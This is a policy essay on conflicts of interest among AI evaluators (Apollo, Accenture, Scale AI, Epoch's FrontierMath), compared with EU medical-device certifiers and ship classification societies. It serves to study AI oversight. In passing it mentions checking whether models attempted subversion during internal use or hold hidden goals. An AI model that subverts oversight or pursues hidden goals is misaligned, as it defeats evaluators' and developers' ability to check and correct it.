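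Before the pilot, Apollo Research set out its expectations in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

By 4 December Apollo was complaining publicly that OpenAI had made the pilot too narrow. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo could hardly assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because it would need records from well beyond that part of training. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent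 Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

Apollo made this complaint less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, while it still depended on the company for access. Its right to describe the limits of its work has therefore already been useful, though OpenAI does not have to remove those limits.

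## Accenture, Scale AI and Epoch AI: evaluators paid or part-owned by developers

METR and Transluce take no money from OpenAI for assessing its models, but some other evaluators have much closer financial ties to developers. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate its models, Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, which ranks models, and OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write a mathematics test. Such ties can bias an evaluator's judgment. They can also give a developer access to the test, in which case even an honest evaluator may publish a misleading score.

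### Anthropic hires Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had promised to embed evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Accenture had agreed to buy Faculty, a British company, for about $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*.

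Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the evaluators' job as attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The evaluators should be able to watch models develop during training, follow Anthropic's decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. As described, this access is broader than what OpenAI offers its assessors, but Anthropic says many details are still undecided.

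Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, calls this a commitment, which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording. If both follow through, they will spend at least $400 million a year on average, far more than the roughly $71 million METR recently raised.

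Anthropic will fund the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the incentive is the same because Anthropic chose its evaluator and pays it. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more honestly once the firms they audited no longer chose or paid them.

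### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture's commercial interest in Claude may be a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore makes money when its clients adopt Claude, and a report that Claude is unsafe could put those clients off. Stanciuc says Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

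Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Investors may have liked the new line of business, since Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too. But the more valuable the relationship is to Accenture, the more it has to lose by upsetting Anthropic.

There are some reasons to worry less. Accenture has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive. It could also sell a competitor's models instead, because it struck a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

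Arthur Andersen's size did not stop it from approving Enron accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, a tiny share of the firm's worldwide income. But the partners who handled Enron depended on that client far more than the firm as a whole did, and Faculty's evaluators could come to depend on a developer in a similar way.

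Under American rules, a financial auditor may buy a client's products in the ordinary way but may not run a joint business with that client. Under a similar rule for AI evaluators, Accenture could keep using Claude Code but would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and running the business group.

A pooled fund would solve only part of this problem. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would put an independent manager in charge of the money and require assessors to have a record of testing models and strong internal security. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran, as a precedent. With such a fund, Anthropic could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with a larger fee, but it could still reward Accenture through the business group. Because funding alone is not enough, the proposal also calls for professional rules and for a second person to check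 an assessor's work.

### What Accenture adds

Anthropic says Accenture's distinctive contribution is its knowledge of how companies use AI. That knowledge could help Faculty notice, for example, that a safeguard that works in a chat window fails once a bank connects the model to its payment system. It is less obviously useful for judging whether a model has hidden goals.

Faculty had also worked on AI safety before the agreement, including for the British government body that became AISI. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, security companies and large audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, but there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. Anthropic already works with both SecureBio and METR.

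The agreement therefore probably provided more staff sooner, but no skill that Anthropic couldn't have found elsewhere. The extra staff are still useful because METR's team at Anthropic is small. But a donor or a government could have paid for the same growth, and Accenture's business knowledge comes from the consulting work that creates its conflict of interest.

### Scale AI ranks its customers

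Scale AI hires people to write and grade the material that developers use to train models. In May 2024 it also launched the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models using private questions and expert raters. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk that models have already been trained on them.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an essay on private evaluators, points out that OpenAI and Cohere bought data from Scale while Scale was ranking their models. A company in this position has a reason to choose questions that suit its best customers. The essay also shows that a ranking can favour customers even if everyone acts in good faith.

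Its experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the experts at two competing data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one new model on each set of answers. Both new models then responded to 805 fresh questions, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which response was better.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
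|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

A customer who saw only GPT-4o's verdict would have called the contest a tie, since the model trained on GPT-4o's answers led by just 7 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess that some chatbot leaderboards use. With Claude as the judge, the model trained on Claude's answers won clearly, by 81 points. Neither judge had any money at stake, but each favored the model that had picked up its preferences through the training data.

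The experiment used only one pair of trained models, and a large group of human experts would probably have more varied tastes than a single language model. But the two judges scored the same responses, so the difference between their verdicts came from the judges. Scale could reduce this bias by using raters who did not help write training data for the models they judge. The essay also suggests that evaluators publish their financial ties and set up barriers between departments, as financial firms do.

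When an evaluator sends a private question to a closed model, the question passes through the developer's servers, and the developer could keep it. Scale therefore said it would feature a model only the first time its developer encountered the questions. This rule makes it harder for a developer to prepare, but it doesn't correct for the raters' tastes.

Scale learned much of what it knew about finding specialists, paying them and checking their work from selling data, so its competence was hard to separate from its conflict of interest. A small non-profit would have struggled to do this work at the same scale. But other organisations can learn to recruit experts, as Epoch AI showed when it assembled a large group of mathematicians.

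### Meta buys almost half of Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

Some of Scale's largest customers weren't reassured. Reuters reported within days that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, was preparing to leave. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had begun to do so before the deal. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors.

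These customers seem to have worried more about leaked secrets than about biased rankings. An order for training data reveals what a developer thinks its next model needs, and Meta, a competitor, now owned almost half of the company that took the orders. Information about every other developer could therefore reach Meta, a danger that ordinary payment for an evaluation doesn't create. Meta's stake is non-voting, which limits its formal power over Scale, but Wang's two roles gave the customers reasonable cause for concern.

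Scale kept publishing rankings. In September 2025 it released SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test on which OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with about 23% each. There is no public evidence that Scale changed its rankings to suit Meta. But Meta had no model close to the lead in programming at the time, so ranking one first would have been implausible, and a closer contest would be a better test of Scale's independence.

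Meta's investment added no obvious skill at evaluation, and Scale lost its chief executive in the deal. The deal also weakened Scale's claim to be neutral just as it was looking for government work. The American AI safety institute had selected Scale as an outside evaluator in February 2025. In a later post, Scale argues that the American government needs a permanent, independent ability to evaluate models, and that private companies "should not get to decide who is prepared". The argument is sound, but Scale could profit from it, and a government that hired Scale would be relying on a company in which a developer holds a large stake.

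### OpenAI pays for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it, and the best models could then solve fewer than 2%. Most answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check, which would have left Epoch little room to favour OpenAI in the marking.

Epoch had not told the public that OpenAI was paying for the problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on them, and Epoch revised its paper around the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. The late disclosure led to a public dispute in January 2025, after a post about it appeared on the forum LessWrong.

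Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most, she said, were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

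Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions. Epoch was still completing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's score, so outsiders could not yet check whether OpenAI's access had helped. OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train on the problems.

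### How seeing a test can raise a score

Even a developer that keeps such a promise can benefit from seeing the test. It could use the problems to choose between versions of a model, or notice which branches of mathematics appear often and buy more training data on those.

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 300 problems and chooses the one that scores highest. If each version has a true success rate of 20%, each score has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the scores varied independently, the highest would on average be about 3.5 points above the true rate. Real versions of a model tend to succeed on the same problems, so the bias would usually be smaller, but the developer can produce it without training on any of the answers. The bias disappears if the evaluator tests the chosen version on new problems.

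Exclusive access is also unfair to other developers. Anthropic and Google could not study the FrontierMath problems as OpenAI could, so OpenAI's models might have ranked higher even if Epoch graded every answer accurately.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power per question, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the lower score isn't good evidence that OpenAI cheated. It does show why the evaluator should run the test itself and say which version it used.

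Epoch now states publicly what OpenAI can see, and it said it would be open with contributors about industry funding. In 2025 it added a much harder set of problems, Tier 4, and withheld 20 of the 48 private ones from OpenAI. When Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, it solved 10 of those 20 problems but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained on the answers, one would expect the opposite result, but the sample is small and the withheld problems may be easier.

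In the same month, Epoch launched a collection of unsolved research problems, chosen so that a program can check proposed solutions. Seeing these problems in advance helps a developer much less, because nobody has the answers. The developer can still practise on them, but a solution would be a real achievement however the model arrived at it.

OpenAI paid for mathematicians' time, but their expertise didn't come from OpenAI or from building models. A foundation or a group of developers could have funded the same work without exclusive access. Perhaps no other funder would have paid as much or as quickly, but that argument is about money rather than competence.

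### A model builder as evaluator

By October 2026 Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating Anthropic's models. Hugging Face hosts other developers' models and also trains its own. One of these, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than a frontier model. The company has published detailed guides to how it trains models, and for about two years it ran a leaderboard of openly available models, all tested under the same conditions.

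Hugging Face therefore fits the practitioner claim better than most outside evaluators do. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Embedded evaluation may make tests hard to repeat, since other researchers can't rerun a test on a model that Anthropic hasn't released.

Hugging Face also has conflicting interests. Its business depends on developers sharing their models, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights private, so bad news about Claude could lead customers to switch to models on Hugging Face's hub. On the other hand, Amazon and Google have invested in both companies and would lose money if Anthropic's value fell. Anthropic would also have reason to hide its training methods from Hugging Face, which could use them, much as it would from OpenAI.

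Hugging Face's experience training models could help it interpret Anthropic's training records, but it is unclear whether Anthropic needs Hugging Face for this, since METR and AISI already employ people with relevant experience. Anthropic could find out by giving the same unfinished model and records to Hugging Face and to a team with no experience training models, then comparing the problems each finds.

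## Notified bodies for medical devices

Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. Similarly, European makers of pacemakers, artificial hips and breast implants have chosen and paid their certifiers since the 1990s. These certifiers, called notified bodies, are usually private organisations that EU member states designate to certify products before they go on sale. After a scandal over breast implants, the EU required notified bodies to be more skilled and more independent, but manufacturers still pay them. Many stopped certifying devices, and manufacturers had to wait for the remaining ones.

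### From application to certificate

An American company needs approval from a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, before it can sell a high-risk device. European authorities don't approve devices this way, as the law firm Covington explains. Manufacturers assess their own low-risk devices, and notified bodies assess medium- and high-risk ones.

The current procedure comes from the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021. The manufacturer of an artificial hip, for example, picks a notified body qualified to assess hips. It can choose one in any member state, but it can't apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal. The manufacturer then signs a contract with the notified body and pays its fee.

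The notified body reviews the company's quality management system, which is the set of procedures and records the company uses to design, make and inspect its products. Auditors visit the factory to see whether staff follow those procedures. Other specialists review the design file, which describes the materials, the test results and the clinical evidence that the device is safe and works. For some of the riskiest implants, an outside panel of experts also comments on the clinical evidence. The notified body can depart from the panel's advice if it explains why.

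A successful manufacturer receives a certificate that lasts up to five years, and can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. Auditors return at least once a year, and at least once every five years they must come without warning. They may test samples, but they mostly check documents and processes, so they depend heavily on the manufacturer's honesty.

### Industrial silicone in breast implants

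Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. From 1998 its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, TÜV's job was to certify PIP's quality system and design dossier under an older EU directive. PIP had permission to use only one gel, a medical-grade silicone called NuSil, but it filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

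TÜV's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit beforehand. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the unauthorised gel from the auditors. TÜV did not examine PIP's business records, so it never saw the invoices for industrial silicone. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

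In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to compensate patients and distributors. By CMS's account, the court thought an unannounced visit would undoubtedly have uncovered the wrong gel. It also thought TÜV should have noticed that PIP's purchases of NuSil gel didn't match the number of implants it made. Neither check requires much knowledge of silicone or surgery, and a bookkeeper with access to the accounts could have made the second.

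The court also criticised TÜV for using auditors from its French affiliate, which wasn't a notified body. The court thought the affiliate should have provided only administrative help and translation.

### What the courts expected of a certifier

The courts took longer to settle whether TÜV had a duty to make these checks. PIP had gone bankrupt, so a German patient sued TÜV for €40,000 and lost in two courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required.

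*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the EU court found notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might break the rules must take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies work to protect patients, which one of the German courts had denied. It left the conditions for patients' damages claims to national law. In June 2017 the German court rejected the patient's claim.

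Under this standard, a certifier that reviews only the documents it receives is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2015 an appeal court reversed the Toulon judgement and ordered the women to repay their compensation. In January 2017 the Toulon court again found TÜV liable, and TÜV said it would appeal. France's highest civil court set aside the 2015 ruling in October 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. Disputes over compensation continued. PIP did deceive TÜV, as TÜV has maintained, but the Toulon court reasoned that a more thorough auditor would have discovered the deception.

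### Shopping for a certificate

In 2012 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph investigated how easily a manufacturer could find a willing certifier. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, experts wrote a dossier for a fictitious hip replacement modelled on a banned product that had reportedly caused problems in thousands of patients. Reporters then posed as representatives of a Chinese device company and approached notified bodies and their sales partners.

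Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the imaginary hip. A representative of one told the reporters that it was on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. The fee depended on whether the device passed. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a sales pitch in Seoul by a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. Its president said in effect that he could guarantee the hip European market access.

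The certifiers disputed the allegations. A spokesman for SGS, one of the certifiers, said its technical review would have flagged the problem and kept the hip off the market, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The Hungarian health authority investigated the bodies in its country and found that they had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, according to the Hungarian Government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*. Team-NB, the trade association for notified bodies, pointed to its code of conduct in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015).

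SGS has a point, because the reporters did not take the hip through a full assessment. The investigation is therefore better evidence of what certifiers promised to win business than of what they would have approved. But another embarrassment followed when a Dutch journalist, Jet Schouten, convinced notified bodies that the netting from a bag of mandarin oranges was surgical mesh (Lenzer, 2018).

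### Skill, duty and incentive

The BMJ's investigators concluded in 2012 that most notified bodies were reluctant to demand clinical data and lacked the capacity to test it against expert advice, as Mesh Medical Device News Desk reports. Earlier that year, BMJ's *Medical Implants* (2012), submitted as evidence to a British parliamentary committee, argued that the law left too much about clinical data to the discretion of notified bodies. A body with no doctors of its own can hardly use that discretion well. The same document notes that American regulators had rejected a PIP implant.

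To detect the fraud at PIP, TÜV needed a clear duty to make unannounced visits and compare the records with the stock. Better scientists would not have helped much, because they would have read the same false documents and made the same announced visits. Apollo Research similarly objects to testing only finished AI models, because the evaluator then sees only what the developer has prepared.

The undercover investigation mainly exposed the pressure on certifiers to please the manufacturers that choose and pay them. An employee of the firm in Seoul told the reporters, "We only focus on how to help our clients." Experiments on auditors' pay in other industries suggest that this pressure can change what auditors report, and even a skilled certifier with clear duties may give in to it.

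### The reforms of 2013 and 2017

Each country used to supervise its own notified bodies, and standards varied. After the PIP scandal, the European Commission and the member states agreed on an action plan under which experts from several countries and the Commission began to inspect the bodies together. The Commission counts 25 of these joint assessments in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014. Countries and notified bodies took part voluntarily at first, but a regulation made them compulsory later in 2013.

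The Commission also told notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced and check samples, and it restricted what they could subcontract. Its later review found that joint assessments had made interpretation of the rules more consistent across Europe, though the Commission was judging its own reform. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, reported in *Intensified surveillance of medical devices* (2015) that the stricter requirements had led some bodies to stop certifying devices.

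A certifier's departure could also hurt manufacturers that had done nothing wrong. Once its designation expired, the certificates it had issued expired too, and its clients could no longer bring the affected products to market. Swissmedic advised manufacturers in this position to allow several months to move to another notified body.

The 2017 regulation went further and required every notified body to apply for a new designation. National authorities work with experts from the Commission and other countries to assess the applicants, then monitor those that succeed. A notified body must also employ enough people with clinical and technical expertise to judge the work of any outside specialists it uses.

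### Hiring from industry without certifying old employers

The regulation requires a product reviewer at a notified body to have a relevant degree and four years' work in healthcare products or a related field. Two of those years must involve the design, manufacture, testing or use of the device technology under review, or the science behind it. Many people with this background have worked for manufacturers, so notified bodies recruit from the industry they assess.

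Several rules limit the resulting conflicts of interest:

- Reviewers can't assess a former employer, or a company they advised, for three years.
- A notified body can't sell a manufacturer consultancy on the devices it assesses.
- The pay of managers and reviewers can't depend on the outcome of an assessment.
- A lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
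- Someone who took no part in the assessment must make the final decision.

Under the three-year ban on assessing a former employer, a notified body's new recruits can work on other manufacturers' devices immediately. The ban is therefore much less restrictive than excluding everyone with past ties to the industry, which Charnock and colleagues consider impractical for AI. But it doesn't cover companies that a reviewer hopes to join.

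In draft text quoted by Covington, the Commission seeks "a reasonable balance" in staff rotation between the experience needed for thorough work and continued neutrality.

A notified body isn't allowed to design or make the kinds of devices it certifies. The EU therefore decided that certifiers of even the riskiest implants need staff with practical experience but don't need to be manufacturers. This is close to the practitioner claim about AI evaluators and the opposite of the builder claim. The comparison is imperfect because a hip implant has a fixed design and a long clinical record, while a frontier model may behave in ways its developer doesn't understand.

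The reforms addressed the competence and duties of notified bodies more than how they are paid. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, so a notified body can still lose a client by being strict. The ban on consultancy would prevent an arrangement like Accenture's with Anthropic if the consultancy concerned the product under review.

### Fewer certifiers and longer queues

The EU had 78 notified bodies for medical devices in 2013, by Covington's count, and almost 70 in January 2015, according to Swissmedic. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) records that only 18 had qualified under the new regulation at the end of 2020, a few months before it applied. Stricter standards contributed to the decline, but British bodies also lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU, and the pandemic delayed inspections.

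The table uses figures from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) and the previous year's survey. The figures for applications and certificates are running totals for Team-NB's members only.

| End of year | Notified bodies under the new rules | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
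| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

Some of the growth comes from new members, whose number rose from 16 to 41. The shortage was still severe. In November 2022, *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported that more than 17,000 certificates under the old rules would expire by the end of 2024. Pending applications then outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one. The EU avoided a mass withdrawal of devices by extending the transition to 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class (MedTech Dive). Many devices could therefore stay on sale for years under rules the EU had judged inadequate.

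An official survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), counted about 32,900 applications and 18,010 certificates by the end of February 2026. The difference between these figures is not the number of pending applications, because manufacturers withdrew some applications and filed others to change existing certificates, and a single application can lead to several certificates.

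Certification also takes a long time. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 60% of notified bodies needed 13 to 18 months from signing the contract to certify both a quality system and a product, and another 29% needed 19 to 24 months. ECA Academy's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports that manufacturers usually waited less than two months to get a contract. AI developers release new frontier models every few months, so a review that took over a year would often finish after a newer model had replaced the one under review.

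Manufacturers account for part of the delay. On average, the file spent 58% of the time with the manufacturer, which had to answer questions or supply missing evidence. In December 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 bodies were accepting new clients. The same number said that manufacturers had asked to submit their technical files late. By then, a shortage of certifiers was probably no longer the main obstacle, though it had been earlier.

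Small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of notified bodies' clients, and they are less able than large firms to bear the cost of a long review. In 2014, CMS predicted that stricter inspections and greater liability would make certification slower and more expensive. According to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, a later study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules. Some of the lost products may have been unsafe, but others may have been useful devices that sold too few units to justify the expense of certification.

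### Are the devices safer?

There were good reasons to want stricter review. Hwang and colleagues compared several hundred devices in a 2016 BMJ paper and found that safety alerts or recalls had affected 27% of those approved first in the EU and 14% of those approved first in the United States. The devices may have differed in other ways, and companies often launched in Europe first because approval was easier there. Confidential reports of injuries and malfunctions also tripled in many European countries in less than ten years, but doctors and manufacturers may have become better at reporting, so this doesn't prove that devices became more dangerous.

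These figures predate the new regulation, so they can't show whether it worked. The number of refusals can't show that either. By February 2026 notified bodies had refused 989 applications, about 3% of the total. In the survey that IPN describes, 39% of refusals were for incomplete applications and 26% were for devices outside the body's authority. Roughly a third were for all other reasons, including weak evidence of safety. Refusals may be rare because certifiers are too lenient, or because their questions lead manufacturers to fix or withdraw poor products before a formal refusal. Researchers would need to compare injury and recall rates for similar devices under the old and new rules to learn whether the extra skill and longer waits have protected patients.

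### The revision under way in 2026

In December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules and relax some of these requirements. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the proposal would move some reusable surgical instruments, software and other products into lower risk classes. Devices that fell into the lowest classes would no longer need a notified body. The proposal would also end fixed recertification every five years, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

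Other parts of the package concern the certifiers. The Commission could charge fees for assessing and monitoring notified bodies, according to a European Parliament summary. Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules* explains that a separate draft regulation would harmonise notified bodies' timelines and make their quotations and costs more transparent. Manufacturers could then compare certifiers more easily, which may put useful pressure on slow or expensive ones but could also encourage certifiers to compete by scrutinising devices less closely.

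In March, Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) expected the EU to adopt the changes by summer 2026, but the work has taken longer. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. As of late November, the full Parliament planned to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

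On 8 December, the member states agreed on their own position. Pharma Deutschland, an industry association, complained in *MDR-Reform* that this version would keep the duty to recertify. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that notified bodies have asked for access to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, so that they can concentrate on the riskiest products. This seems sensible, because a certifier that can see reports about many manufacturers' devices is more likely to spot a problem than one that sees only its own clients' files.

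TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members earn money from those checks, but PIP is a reason to take the warning seriously. The association would instead give lighter and cheaper assessments to manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Such a scheme would need evidence beyond a clean audit history, because PIP kept its certificate for years while its staff hid the gel.

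## Classification societies for ships

Classification societies write the engineering rules for ships, approve the plans, and send surveyors aboard for as long as a ship is in service. Their role is broader than that of notified bodies, which certify medical devices mainly by checking files and factories. Classification societies own no shipyards and run no shipping lines, so they are the closest equivalent in an older industry to an expert AI evaluator that builds no frontier models. More than 50 organisations do this work, but the 12 members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) set the standards for over 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

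### How the societies know ships without building them

A society's rules cover many details, including how thick the steel in a hull must be and how much of it may rust away. Before construction, the society's engineers check the shipyard's drawings against these rules. Its surveyors then inspect the work in the yard.

Once a ship is in service, its surveys follow a five-year cycle. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), one of the leading societies, surveys each ship every year, with an intermediate survey halfway through the cycle and a much more thorough Special Survey every five years, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012). In a Special Survey, surveyors examine the inside of the tanks for corrosion and fatigue. They also rely on ultrasonic measurements of the steel's thickness (gauging), usually taken by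 a firm the owner hires. ABS can order repairs before it renews a ship's certificate, and it can suspend or cancel the certificate. Most owners can't register or insure a ship without a certificate.

The societies employ naval architects, marine engineers and former ships' officers, and they fund their own research. Their staff have worked on ships but the societies don't build them, which fits the practitioner claim about AI evaluators better than the builder claim. Their greatest advantage is probably their records. A shipyard knows its own designs well but may see little of a ship after delivery, whereas a large society follows thousands of ships from many yards and learns where hulls crack after twenty years at sea. AI evaluators are too new to have records like these.

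Even a good survey has limits. In sworn testimony published by the lower house of the French parliament (Assemblée nationale, 2003), Bernard Anne of the French society Bureau Veritas said that societies do not guarantee a ship's condition. He said this was the job of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, and that surveys were "statistical" because surveyors can't see everything.

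### Who pays the surveyor

The first classification societies worked for insurers. In the 1760s, marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London paid for a register that graded ships, so they could set premiums. If a grade was too generous, the insurers who had paid for it lost money.

Shipowners resented some of the grades and started a rival register in 1799. The two merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register, which had owners, merchants and insurers on its committee and charged owners for surveys. One likely reason for charging owners is that an insurer could learn a ship's grade from a colleague without subscribing, but an owner who wanted the grade had to pay for the survey. Other societies also began with mixed interests. About 600 shipowners, shipbuilders and insurers met in Hamburg in 1867 to set up Germanischer Lloyd.

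Today the owner chooses and pays the society while the ship is in service, and the shipyard normally pays during construction. ABS is a non-profit and Lloyd's Register belongs to a charity, which protects them from shareholders who want higher profits. Both still need owners to choose them, so clients who want easier surveys can put pressure on them.

Societies also work for governments. International agreements require flag states to certify that their ships meet rules on safety and pollution, and many states authorise societies to do this for them. A surveyor typically carries out the classification survey, under a contract with the owner, and the flag state's survey on the same visit. After an accident, a society may argue that it was acting for a state and shares the state's immunity from lawsuits.

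### The Erika

The Erika, a Maltese-registered oil tanker built in 1975, broke up in a storm in the Bay of Biscay in December 1999 while carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The spill polluted several hundred kilometres of French coast. RINA, an Italian society, had taken over the ship's classification from Bureau Veritas the year before.

At the Erika's annual survey in November 1999, RINA's surveyor noticed corrosion and asked for thickness measurements, but allowed the owner to wait until January, and the ship kept its class. French investigators later found that parts of the ship were 30–50% corroded (Oil & Gas Journal, *French report says corrosion weakened the tanker Erika*, 2000). They concluded that it would not have broken up if it had been as seaworthy as the societies still claimed 20 days before the accident (MarineLink, *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion*, 2000).

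Experts appointed by the French courts blamed corrosion inside the No. 2 ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep a ship stable. They thought RINA should have been able to detect it in its 1999 surveys, according to ITIC, an insurer of maritime professionals. RINA had the methods to do so, since classification societies routinely measure the thickness of steel, but it let the ship sail before anyone had taken the measurements.

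RINA believed it had acted correctly and attributed the loss to a crack low in the hull. But MarineLink also reported that RINA had not gathered information on the Erika's eight sister ships, all of which had suffered structural problems, serious ones in three cases. The industry's long record of failures helps only if surveyors know about the failures relevant to the ship they are inspecting.

Total, the French oil company that chartered the Erika, also vetted the tanker using its own procedure and accepted it. The French courts found that a proper inspection under that procedure would have revealed the ship's weaknesses, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgements. Total had a strong interest in safety, because a spill would badly damage its reputation, but that wasn't enough to make it inspect carefully.

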